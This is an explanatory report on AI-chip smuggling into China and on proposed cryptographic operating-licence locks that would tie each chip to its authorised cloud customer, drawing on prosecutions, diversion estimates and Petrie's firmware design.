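# Licence keys that lock an AI chip to its authorised cloud customer

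## Why chips are diverted and what a licence key would change

An AI chip is a processor for the large, repetitive calculations that train and run systems such as chatbots. Most of the powerful ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts where these chips may go, but smugglers still get them into China. Researchers have therefore proposed a technical lock that lets a chip compute only while it holds an operating licence, a small digitally signed file or message that permits that particular chip to run for a limited time or amount of work. A thief could not renew the licence, so a stolen chip would stop working once its licence ran out.

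### From the factory to the cloud

Nvidia designs a chip and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. Nvidia then sells it to a server builder, such as Super Micro Computer in California or Gigabyte in Taiwan, which mounts it in a server with other chips, memory and cooling. The server goes, directly or through a distributor, to a data-centre operator or cloud provider. The cloud provider's customers rent time on the chip over a network and have no physical access to it.

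Nvidia knows more about the first of these sales than about the later ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that the supply chain was "very complicated and very vast" and had "all sorts of leakages", according to Business Today. He said Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export rules but knows very little about what happens once they resell the systems.

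A chip can be diverted at any handover after the first. Sometimes the buyer is a front. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After inspectors had seen the chips, the smuggler shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but investigators can take years to expose one and add it to a blacklist.

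Reselling diverted chips in China is also profitable, and Chinese law does not forbid it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that chips on the Chinese grey market can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one deal it lists, hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million.

### The rules the smugglers are evading

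Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods abroad without government permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department grants this permission through an export licence, which is a legal document and separate from the licence key on a chip. The department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, an aggregator's summary of news reports, states that the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025 and that the Trump administration declined to enforce it. It also states that since spring 2026 the Commerce Department has licensed Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the company's best, for Chinese buyers case by case. On 16 November 2026 the department extended the licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand,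 Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, as CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports. Foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China must also obtain licences by mid-February 2027 to continue doing so.

These rules cover whole countries partly because officials have no reliable way to find out who holds a chip after export. One of CNAS's main complaints is that controls burden hospitals as well as front companies when officials cannot tell them apart. A lock that let only the authorised owner use the chip would, in principle, allow narrower rules.

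### How many chips get through

The largest American chip-diversion prosecution shows how badly paper checks can fail. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, accuses three people associated with a server maker that the press has identified as Super Micro. Two of them allegedly had executives of a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1") order servers as though for its own use. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. According to the release, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

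When auditors came, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the machines that had already left. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them to the dummies, in view of a surveillance camera. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, denies the charges. The plea makes the core allegations much harder to doubt, though no court has yet tested the full $2.5 billion figure.

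Serial numbers were more useful in the Gigabyte case, but only after the system had reached China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte matched them to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company said it did not know how the equipment had got to Shanghai. Its customers had promised in writing not to divert equipment, and it said it would halt further shipments if this one had broken the agreement. Halting shipments would not affect the system already in Shanghai.

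C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These sums are small compared with the Super Micro case. The figures are good evidence that the routes are open, but they are a poor measure of volume because the method counts a chip only where a document mentions it explicitly.

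The best available estimate of the total comes from a model by Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

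Epoch AI used two methods to reach that number. The first added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or overstated claims and up for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of Chinese grey-market vendors that reporters had found by a plausible yearly volume for each, from 204 to 12,000 chips. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that some overlap was to be expected.

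The least certain number in the model is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing, together account for roughly nine-tenths of the alleged total in the case list. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from the difference between the number of GPUs it imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites, and the model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

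The analyst Aqib Zakaria, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reached a similar cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, though he built on an earlier CNAS estimate that Epoch AI also used. In customs data cited on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each treats re-exported goods, but a gap this large is consistent with large-scale smuggling. It seems safe to say that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, but a more precise figure would be unreliable.

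None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Those chips stay with their owner, so a lock against diversion would not prevent the rentals unless its terms also limited who may rent them.

### One stolen server, four remedies

Suppose thieves take a server from a cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur and plug it in a week later in Shenzhen.

A server diverted to China starts up and works as before, because the export licence under which it left the United States has no effect on how it runs. The licence matters later, if at all, when prosecutors want to show that nobody had permission to send the server there.

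Location verification checks where a chip is, for instance by measuring how long its authenticated replies take to reach servers in known places. Here it would show that the server was no longer in Malaysia, or the replies would stop. Either result would be useful to investigators, but the server would keep computing unless something else acted on that information.

A remote off command is a message from the manufacturer or a government that disables the chip. It is the simplest form of what critics call a kill switch. It could work within seconds of a theft report, but only if the message reaches the chip. Thieves who keep the server off the internet, or filter its incoming traffic, can run it indefinitely.

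A chip with an operating licence stops working unless the issuer (the body that decides whether a chip gets a licence) keeps renewing it. Suppose each chip in the server had 30 days left on its licence when the thieves took it. The provider reports the theft, and the issuer stops renewing. The server works in Shenzhen as well as it did in Kuala Lumpur for up to 30 days, and then the chips halt or slow drastically. Cutting the network cable does not prevent this, because the chips need no shutdown command. Researchers call this offline licensing, since a chip can run without a permanent connection and someone can carry a new licence to it by hand.

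The example favours the idea because the owner is honest and raises the alarm. In the Super Micro case, if the allegations are right, the registered buyer was part of the scheme. Company-1 could have requested a fresh licence every month and passed it on to China, and the servers there would have kept running. An operating licence alone is therefore much better at stopping theft than at stopping a corrupt customer. It would still give the issuer some leverage over such a customer. Today the seller's control over a server largely ends at delivery, but with a licence the issuer can demand evidence at each renewal of where the chip is and who has it. Thousands of empty replicas in a warehouse could not have provided that evidence, though the real servers in China might have responded over the internet in their place. Most proposals therefore combine the licence with some check on location or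 ownership.

### How a chip can tell a real licence from a forged one

The lock rests on a handful of standard techniques from cryptography and chip security.

**Public and private keys** are mathematically linked pairs of very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret but can share the public key with anyone, because working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. In a licensing scheme, the issuer's private key is the signing key, and chips hold only the matching public key. A thief who takes a chip apart and reads out its key therefore gets nothing that would help him forge a licence.

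**A digital signature** is a number computed from a message and a private key. If *m* is the text of a licence, the issuer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and sends both *m* and *s*. The chip then computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if *s* was made from that exact message with the matching private key. Changing "30 days" to "300 days" in *m* makes the check fail. The weak point is the public key in the chip. An attacker who could replace it with his own could sign his own licences, so the chip must store the key where nobody can rewrite it.

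A **device ID** is an identifier that is unique to one chip and hard to alter. Including the ID in the signed message means that a licence for one chip won't work on another. Because a bare number is easy to copy, a careful design also gives each chip its own private key, which the chip uses to sign a challenge and prove its identity. Unlike a label, this key can't be peeled off and moved to another machine.

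A **nonce** is a number used once. The chip generates a random number for each licence request, sends it with the request, and accepts only a licence that contains the same number. Otherwise, thieves could record the last valid licence and feed it to the chip again every month.

**Firmware** is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. It is the cheapest place to put a licence check because the manufacturer can update it after sale, but it is also the first thing an attacker would want to replace.

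**Secure boot** guards against that replacement. At start-up, permanent code in the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to run firmware that fails the check. Firmware released before the licence check was added would still have a valid signature, so the chip also needs rollback protection, a one-way counter that prevents it from running older versions.

**Attestation** is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. The chip uses its own private key to sign the statement together with a nonce that the other party chose, which shows that the statement is fresh. Before renewing a licence, an issuer can use attestation to confirm that the chip is genuine and its lock is still in place.

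A chip accepts a licence if the signature verifies, the device ID matches its own and the nonce is the one it just sent. Other devices have used these checks for decades. The hard part is making them secure against an attacker who owns the hardware, has plenty of money and faces no time limit.

### Where the idea came from and how far it has got

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers brought the proposal into the export-control debate in January 2024 with CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. *Secure, Governable Chips* described a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and any required operating licence were up to date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The timing was partly due to the US Commerce Department's request in October 2023 for hardware-based solutions that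 might allow it to exempt some chips from its controls.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed the approach the same year under the name offline licensing. In the version that CNAS summarised that December, the chip counts its own operations, and the licence runs out after a set number of them instead of on a set date. James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, has since worked out two designs, one that could run in firmware alone and one that builds the lock into the circuits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Petrie also co-wrote, draws on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It treats licensing as a tool for later, should the risks of AI warrant it or the chip's holder be less trusted, and lists protection against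 physical tampering as an unsolved problem.

CNAS points out that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the features a licence key would need. It notes that iPhones use such features to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Some manufacturers also sell licences that let them switch off certain chip functions remotely. But the commercial versions are mostly designed for owners who want the protection, and few could withstand a well-funded attacker with the chip in a laboratory.

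In December 2024 CNAS found no widely deployed technical means of preventing an unauthorised holder from using an exported AI chip, and as of 4 December 2026 no manufacturer had publicly deployed a complete export-control lock. Nvidia takes milder measures. It offers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate could help detect and prevent smuggling. It also denies service and support to diverted systems, according to its statement in Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). A buyer willing to pay double for smuggled chips has presumably taken the loss of support into account.

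CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to make the hardware secure enough. It suggested starting sooner with firmware updates, as an extra precaution for exports to countries with a high risk of diversion, then making chips that show evidence of tampering, and later chips that resist it. Its plan also requires a record of who owns each chip and physical inspections where tampering is a concern.

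## How a chip checks a licence in firmware

The quickest way to add a licence check to an AI chip is to change its firmware, because the manufacturer does not have to redesign the chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) tries to describe the simplest such lock that a manufacturer could release within a year. He wanted it to greatly hinder unauthorised owners without causing authorised ones much trouble, and to use licences that later, more secure chips could also read. He presents the design as a best guess because chip makers publish little about the internals of their products.

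### From power-on to halt

An operating licence in Petrie's design is a small file containing three fields and the issuer's signature over all three. The fields are the device ID of the chip that may use the licence, a licence ID that goes up with each new licence, and a usage allowance measured in clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step, and an AI chip runs for more than a billion cycles a second.

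Once the chip has powered on and completed secure boot, the licensing code in its firmware does the following:

1. It searches the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, for a licence that the chip has not yet used.
2. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches the chip's own, that the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a reasonable number (not negative, for example), and that the signature is valid.
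3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computation until a valid licence arrives.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its licence ID as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and goes back to step 1.

A licence contains a device ID *d*, a licence ID *n*, an allowance *a* and a signature *s*. The chip stores its own ID *D* and the highest licence ID it has used, *N*. It accepts the licence only if *d* = *D*, *n* > *N*, *a* > 0 and Verify(public key, (*d*, *n*, *a*), *s*) is true. It then sets *N* to *n* and adds *a* to the remaining allowance.

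The chip records the licence before adding the allowance because otherwise an owner could cut the power between the two steps and use the same licence again. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about this class of attack, in which someone times a power loss to stop a chip from updating its permanent records.

Because *n* must exceed *N*, an owner also has to use licences in sequence. Someone who holds numbers 5, 6 and 7 and uses 7 first can no longer use the other two. Petrie suggests letting the chip store several licences so that it can move to the next one without interrupting a job. Large training jobs would need this, because thousands of chips may be working in step and one that halts can hold up the rest.

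Petrie puts the issuer's public key inside the firmware file, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. This makes the key easy to replace through an update, but anyone who can sign firmware as the manufacturer can also swap the key or remove the licence check. The lock therefore depends on the manufacturer's secret key as much as on the issuer's.

### How long a licence lasts

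Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. He does not give a clock rate for the chip, and the rate determines how long the licence lasts. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the sum is:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Real chips change speed as they work. NVIDIA (2024) lists a base clock of 1,080 MHz and a boost clock of 1,785 MHz for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100. On that card, the example licence would last about 10.7 days at the base clock and 6.5 days at the boost clock.

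A 30-day licence, like the one in the Kuala Lumpur example, would need about 4.6 × 10^15 cycles at the boost clock. Thieves who slowed the chip to its base clock could make the licence last almost 50 days, though they would get no more computation out of it.

A licence that allows a set number of cycles has no expiry date, so if nobody activates it, it stays valid for as long as the chip's firmware accepts it, even if the server spends a year in a warehouse. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock, which keeps calendar time, so that a licence could also set a deadline for activation. The clock would itself need protection against attempts to slow it down, for instance by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

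### What to count and what to switch off

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND divided licensing into a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that the chip takes when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues report that Kulp's team listed many quantities a meter could count. The best choice depends on what the issuer wants to control.

Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to measuring how much AI work a chip has done, since training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Chips handle floating-point numbers, which allow high accuracy, separately from integers, which allow high speed, so a meter that covered only one kind would miss work done with the other. Memory transfers show how much of a model and its data the chip is moving. Traffic between chips is a sign that many of them are working on one model, so an issuer could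 meter that traffic to restrict large training runs without restricting small jobs. Energy use, like clock cycles, shows only how heavily someone is using the hardware.

Petrie chose clock cycles because his lock only has to turn a chip on or off. Cycles correspond closely to time in use, which is simple to regulate, and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably also has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. Clock cycles seem the right choice for dealing with theft, because it doesn't matter what the thief computes. They would suit an issuer badly if it wanted to let a customer run existing models but not train new ones, since both use up cycles in the same way.

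Many chips already count operations and data transfers with performance counters, which programmers use to find the slow parts of their code. But users can reset these counters, so a licensing scheme would need a meter that resets only under specified conditions, such as when a new licence arrives.

Detailed counts can also reveal what a customer is doing. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, describes a confidential mode that protects a customer's data and code from the data centre's operator. In that mode the H100 disables its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer how the customer is using the chip. A running total of clock cycles should reveal much less, which is another advantage of using it.

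Petrie's chip halts completely when its licence expires. A chip could instead run at reduced capacity, either overall or in one function such as memory transfers. This throttling would do less harm to an honest owner whose renewal is late, but it would also leave a thief with some usable computing power. If expired chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed, for example, a smuggler's 2,400 chips could still do roughly the work of 240. If the concern is large-scale training, throttling only the traffic between chips would be a better compromise, since small jobs could continue. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how attackers might get around throttling on current chips.

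Petrie's proposed defences are least specific for the meter and the halt. An attacker might feed the meter false readings, so he proposes comparing several measurements and discarding the rest of the allowance if they disagree. An attacker might also run work that avoids the points where the firmware compares the meter with the allowance, so he proposes tying that comparison to operations that the chip performs often and that are hard to disable. If an attacker tries to disable the halt itself, Petrie says only that the defence will depend on how the manufacturer implements it, so nobody outside the manufacturer can judge that defence until there is an implementation to examine.

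### Altered firmware, old firmware and copied licences

Petrie worries most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, such as a software trick that works on every chip, which would defeat the lock. An attack that takes a week of laboratory work per chip is tolerable, because few smugglers could afford to do it at scale.

Replacing the firmware would be the most damaging trick of this kind. Secure boot blocks altered firmware. Rollback protection blocks older versions, but only after someone has raised the minimum version number that the chip will accept. The factory can do this on new chips before sale. On chips already in use, the owner has to do it after installing the update, and might skip this step to keep the option of going back. Petrie proposes that the issuer check the minimum version through attestation. If a chip's existing attestation leaves out that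 number, the manufacturer would have to add it.

Rollback protection does not help if the current firmware has a flaw. The manufacturer can fix the flaw in a new release and raise the minimum version, but this protects only the chips that install the release. An issuer could refuse to renew licences for unpatched chips, which would make honest owners update. But someone who could already bypass the lock would not need a renewal, and could keep exploiting the flaw indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants the manufacturer's staff and independent reviewers to test each release thoroughly before it ships, and wants cash rewards for researchers who report flaws privately.

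The lock relies on the device ID to stop an owner from using one licence on many chips. For a chip that left the factory without one, Petrie suggests generating a random ID and writing it to secure memory. The owner must be able to read the ID, because a licence request has to include it, but must not be able to rewrite it.

### Stopping a licence from working twice

The chip also has to keep a record of which licences it has used. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, an attacker can copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards to use the licence again. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

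A safer place is an eFuse, a tiny element that a chip can change once and never change back. Because each fuse works only once, the simplest way to count with them is to burn one for every licence. Petrie thinks a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Suppose it has 100 and should last five years:

1,826 days ÷ 100 licences ≈ 18 days per licence

With only 30 spare bits, each licence would have to last about two months, and a thief with an unused licence could run the chip for that long. Daily licences would need far more fuses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small locks into a chip's circuits and allows about 2,000 one-time bits for daily licences over five years.

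Restarts make the shortage worse. In the 2024 design, switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence, and the next start uses a new one. A chip with 18-day licences that restarted every 30 days would use two licences between restarts, so its 100 bits would last 1,500 days, or a little over four years. With weekly restarts, they would last 100 weeks. After that, the chip could not record another licence and would stop working, even for an honest owner.

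A chip could avoid this waste by keeping its meter reading through a restart, but it would need memory that only the chip can rewrite. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a capacitor could hold enough charge for the chip to copy the reading to flash memory as the power fails. They also suggest saving the reading at intervals, perhaps hourly, since flash memory is slow and wears out with constant writing. The flash would still need protection against an attacker who restores an old copy of the reading.

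Petrie's other solution needs no record of used licences. Each time the chip starts or runs out of allowance, it generates a request containing a new nonce, and the owner passes the request to the issuer for signing. This works only if the nonces are long and unpredictable. In a 2025 paper, Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

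The two methods differ most when someone steals a server. The thieves in the Kuala Lumpur example have to unplug the server to move it. If the server stores licences in advance, the thieves lose the rest of the current licence but can use any spare ones in memory. If it uses nonces and its allowance starts at zero each time it powers on, as Petrie specifies in the later paper, the chips start up in Shenzhen with no allowance, and the issuer will refuse their requests for new licences.

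The nonce method makes even honest owners depend on the issuer at every restart, whereas stored licences would let them load months of permission at once. After a power cut, every chip in the building needs a new exchange of messages with the issuer. Software could handle this in seconds for owners with an internet connection, because the issuer can sign requests from approved chips automatically. A data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security would need someone to carry the requests out and the licences back in. This inconvenience seems worth accepting for a lock against theft, at least at connected sites.

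### What the H100 already has

Petrie's claim that existing chips could support such a lock rests mainly on the H100 NVL product brief. In it, NVIDIA states that a component called the CEC checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start, and that the CEC provides rollback protection, key revocation and remote attestation. Petrie reasons that rollback protection requires secure permanent memory, because the chip has to keep the minimum version number somewhere. The inference is fair, but as Petrie acknowledges, it doesn't establish how much of that memory is free for recording licences. If little or none is free, only the nonce method, of the two methods, would work.

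The H100 also has a strong form of device ID. According to Nertney, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each chip and destroys all other copies during manufacturing. The chip can prove its identity by signing an attestation that includes a nonce of at least 128 bits. Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate, and its online service will then reject that chip's attestations.

These features do not yet lock a chip to a licence, because the user decides what to do when attestation fails. A customer can decline to put data on a GPU that fails the check, but a smuggler's customer can skip the check and use the chip in its standard mode. Nvidia designed the confidential mode to protect data from software attacks and basic physical ones. Nertney lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, but a smuggler with the chip in hand could attempt them.

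Older Nvidia chips have some of the same features. Nvidia says in a post on its developer site that firmware authentication began with the V100, the first chip of its Volta generation. It says the next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause an error, such as skipping a check. The H100's generation, Hopper, added a tamper-resistant starting point for these checks on the GPU and a start-up process that others can verify through attestation.

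However, chips of the same model can have different security features. During a shortage of the CEC component, Nvidia began selling some Ampere cards, including a version of the widely used A100, both with and without it. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* says that the cards without the component keep secure boot and rollback protection but lose firmware attestation and key revocation. Such a card might be able to run Petrie's licence check, but an issuer could not use firmware attestation to confirm that the card's owner had installed the check and blocked the older firmware.

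Documents for complete Hopper systems provide similar but less specific evidence. NVIDIA says that its DGX servers with H100 chips, or with the later H200 from the same family, block the installation of unsigned firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that Hopper systems using its Secure AI feature with firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware prevents the downgrade or only that NVIDIA advises against it. None of this evidence covers the Blackwell chips that turned up in Shanghai in the Gigabyte case, so a designer would have to check that generation separately.

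### Three months for a prototype, on paper

Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He thought this was probably simpler than building the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence check does not have to distinguish between types of work. He called his estimates rough and made them without access to the chips' internal designs.

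Firmware licence checks for AI chips remain untested, and as of 4 December 2026 nobody appears to have published a working prototype. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing mechanisms for AI hardware as nascent, and Petrie still called his firmware lock a proposal.

Secure boot restricts an H100 to firmware that Nvidia has signed, so independent researchers cannot load their own licence check. They could try one on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits a user can reconfigure. O'Gara and colleagues recommend starting with these chips to test protections against tampering when chip designers will not cooperate. Such a test could show that the sequence of checks works, but not how much spare secure memory an H100 has or whether the H100 would stay halted.

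Even a finished update would reach only the chips whose holders installed it. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law where they can. Elsewhere, they could make it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures might work on a cloud provider that expects to keep buying from Nvidia. They would have little effect on the holders of the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents already smuggled into China, who can keep using their current firmware.

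## Tying the licence to one cloud customer

The operating licence in Petrie's firmware design contains a chip's device ID but nothing about the chip's owner. Adding the owner's name would not help, because a chip cannot check whose building it is in or whose staff are running it. It works for anyone who can supply a valid licence. To tie a chip to one cloud customer, the issuer therefore has to control who can obtain licences for that chip.

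O'Gara and colleagues suggest licences for chips exported to countries with a higher risk of theft or re-export, so that a diverted chip loses some or all of its function. They leave open how an issuer should distribute the licences, which they consider mainly a policy question.

### Four ways to bring the customer in

The simplest method is a registry, a database that lists each chip's device ID, current owner and site. When a licence request arrives, the issuer looks up the device ID and signs the licence only if the request came from the registered owner's account. CNAS's plan includes a record of who owns each chip, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining location checks with a central registry. The other three methods below are inferences from standard practice in software licensing and payments.

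Manufacturers already hold parts of such a registry. Bloomberg traced the Blackwell system in Shanghai to Gigabyte by entering its serial number into a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte used its own records to trace the system to the Malaysian customer, whom it did not name, as Business Standard's *Gigabyte traces Nvidia AI servers found in China to Malaysian customer* reports. Another company at the Shanghai site had disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but no serial numbers, so those servers are harder to trace. With a central registry, officials could have looked up the Blackwell system's registered owner in seconds. But a registry shows only who is supposed to have a chip, because a smuggler will not report moving it.

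Activation after delivery means shipping chips with no usage allowance and issuing the first licences only once the customer has received the chips. Gift cards similarly have no value until a cashier activates them, so there is little point in stealing one from the rack. Each chip would sign its first request with its own private key, and the issuer would compare the device IDs with the shipping list.

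A licence server is a machine at the customer's site that holds permission for the whole site and passes it on to the chips for short periods. Engineering firms use such servers to share a limited number of software licences among their staff. An issuer could authorise the server for 30 days at a time, and the server could give each chip one day. Chips could then restart after a power cut without contacting the issuer, which would remove much of the inconvenience of the nonce method. Thieves who took the chips but not the server would get a day's use at most. However, the server needs a signing key that the chips will accept, so the issuer would have to limit that key to the site's device IDs and protect it against theft.

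A customer key gives the buyer a veto. Each chip stores two public keys, the issuer's and the customer's, and accepts a licence *L* only if both signatures on it are valid:

Verify(issuer's public key, *L*, *s*₁) = true and Verify(customer's public key, *L*, *s*₂) = true

The issuer would write the customer's public key to the chip at activation. A thief who bribed someone at the issuer would still need the customer's signature to get a licence. The signatures would also give investigators a record of every licence the customer requested, but they would offer no protection against the customer itself.

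### One shipment from sale to resale

Suppose a Malaysian cloud provider orders 1,000 H100 chips in 125 servers of eight chips each. The issuer uses a registry, activation after delivery and a customer key. Each licence allows 30 days of computing. The chips use nonces and lose any remaining allowance when they lose power.

Before the sale, the issuer checks who owns the provider and sets up the provider's account and key. The issuer also gives the server builder a 24-hour licence for each chip to test the machines. The builder sends back a list of the device IDs in each server. When the builder switches the servers off for shipping, the chips lose any remaining test allowance, so they are not licensed to compute in transit.

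After delivery, the provider installs and switches on the servers. Each chip generates a request, the provider signs it, and the issuer checks the device ID against the builder's list. If only 960 chips send requests in the first week, the issuer knows which 40 are missing and can ask where they are. From then on, the issuer signs about 12,000 licences a year for the shipment, plus extras for restarts.

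Three months later a server fails and the provider sends it for repair. The issuer marks the server's eight chips as at the repair shop, stops accepting the provider's requests for them and gives the shop a test licence. If the technician replaces a fan, the device IDs stay the same and the provider can resume renewals when the server returns. If the technician replaces a chip, the issuer has to retire the old device ID and register the new one. In discussing limits on which chips may connect to each other, O'Gara and colleagues point out that faults in large clusters are common enough that a scheme should allow for replacements.

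The issuer should stop renewing the old chip's licence before it activates the replacement. Otherwise a dishonest provider could report 50 working chips as broken, receive 50 more and run all 100. The issuer should also ask for the broken chips back, or for proof that they were destroyed.

After two years the provider sells 400 of the chips to a company in Thailand. Both companies sign a transfer request, and the issuer checks the buyer and any export licence that the move requires. It then updates the registry and replaces the customer key on each chip sold. The chips must therefore keep the customer key in memory that the issuer can rewrite, because a key in one-time fuses would tie each chip permanently to its first owner.

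The issuer must also be able to transfer a chip without the old owner's signature, because the owner may have gone bankrupt or a lender may have repossessed the hardware. Lenders accept AI servers as security. Shanghai Innovation Bank lent 96 million yuan, about $14 million, against the Blackwell rack in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times. A rack that might stop working within weeks would have been much poorer security, so a lock could make smuggling harder to finance. The lock would also lead honest lenders to ask the issuer for guarantees before lending to an ordinary cloud provider.

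### Three diversions of the same shipment

The date the 1,000 chips would stop working depends on when someone diverts them and how they handle licences. The last column of the table assumes the stored-licence method, with one 30-day licence in use and two spares in each chip's memory.

| Point of diversion | Chips that use nonces | Chips with two spare licences |
|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Never start | Never start |
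| After activation | Stop when unplugged and do not restart | Run for up to 60 days on the spares |
| With the customer's help | Run until the issuer stops renewing, then for up to 30 days | Run until the issuer stops renewing, then for up to 90 days |

If thieves take the servers on the way from the airport, the chips have no allowance. The thieves could generate valid requests but could not add the provider's signature, and the issuer would see that nobody had confirmed delivery.

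If thieves take the servers from the data centre after activation, unplugging them erases the current allowance, as in the earlier theft from Kuala Lumpur. If the thieves kept a chip running on batteries during the journey, they could use it for at most the rest of its 30-day allowance.

None of the four methods stops the chips from working elsewhere if the provider helps to move them. Suppose the provider itself ships all 125 servers to Shenzhen. On starting up, each chip generates a request containing a new nonce. Staff in Shenzhen send the request to the provider's office in Kuala Lumpur, which signs it and forwards it to the issuer. The device ID is on the registry, the request comes from the right account and both signatures are valid, so the new licence could be back in Shenzhen within seconds. A licence server would not prevent this either, because the provider could connect it to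 the chips over the internet or send it to Shenzhen with them.

The chips then run until somebody discovers the move, and for up to 30 days afterwards. If discovery takes a year, shorter licences would reduce only the last 30 days. Customer binding therefore protects an honest cloud provider well, and it stops anyone who steals or buys chips without the provider's cooperation from using them. If the provider is part of the scheme, the issuer needs evidence from another source.

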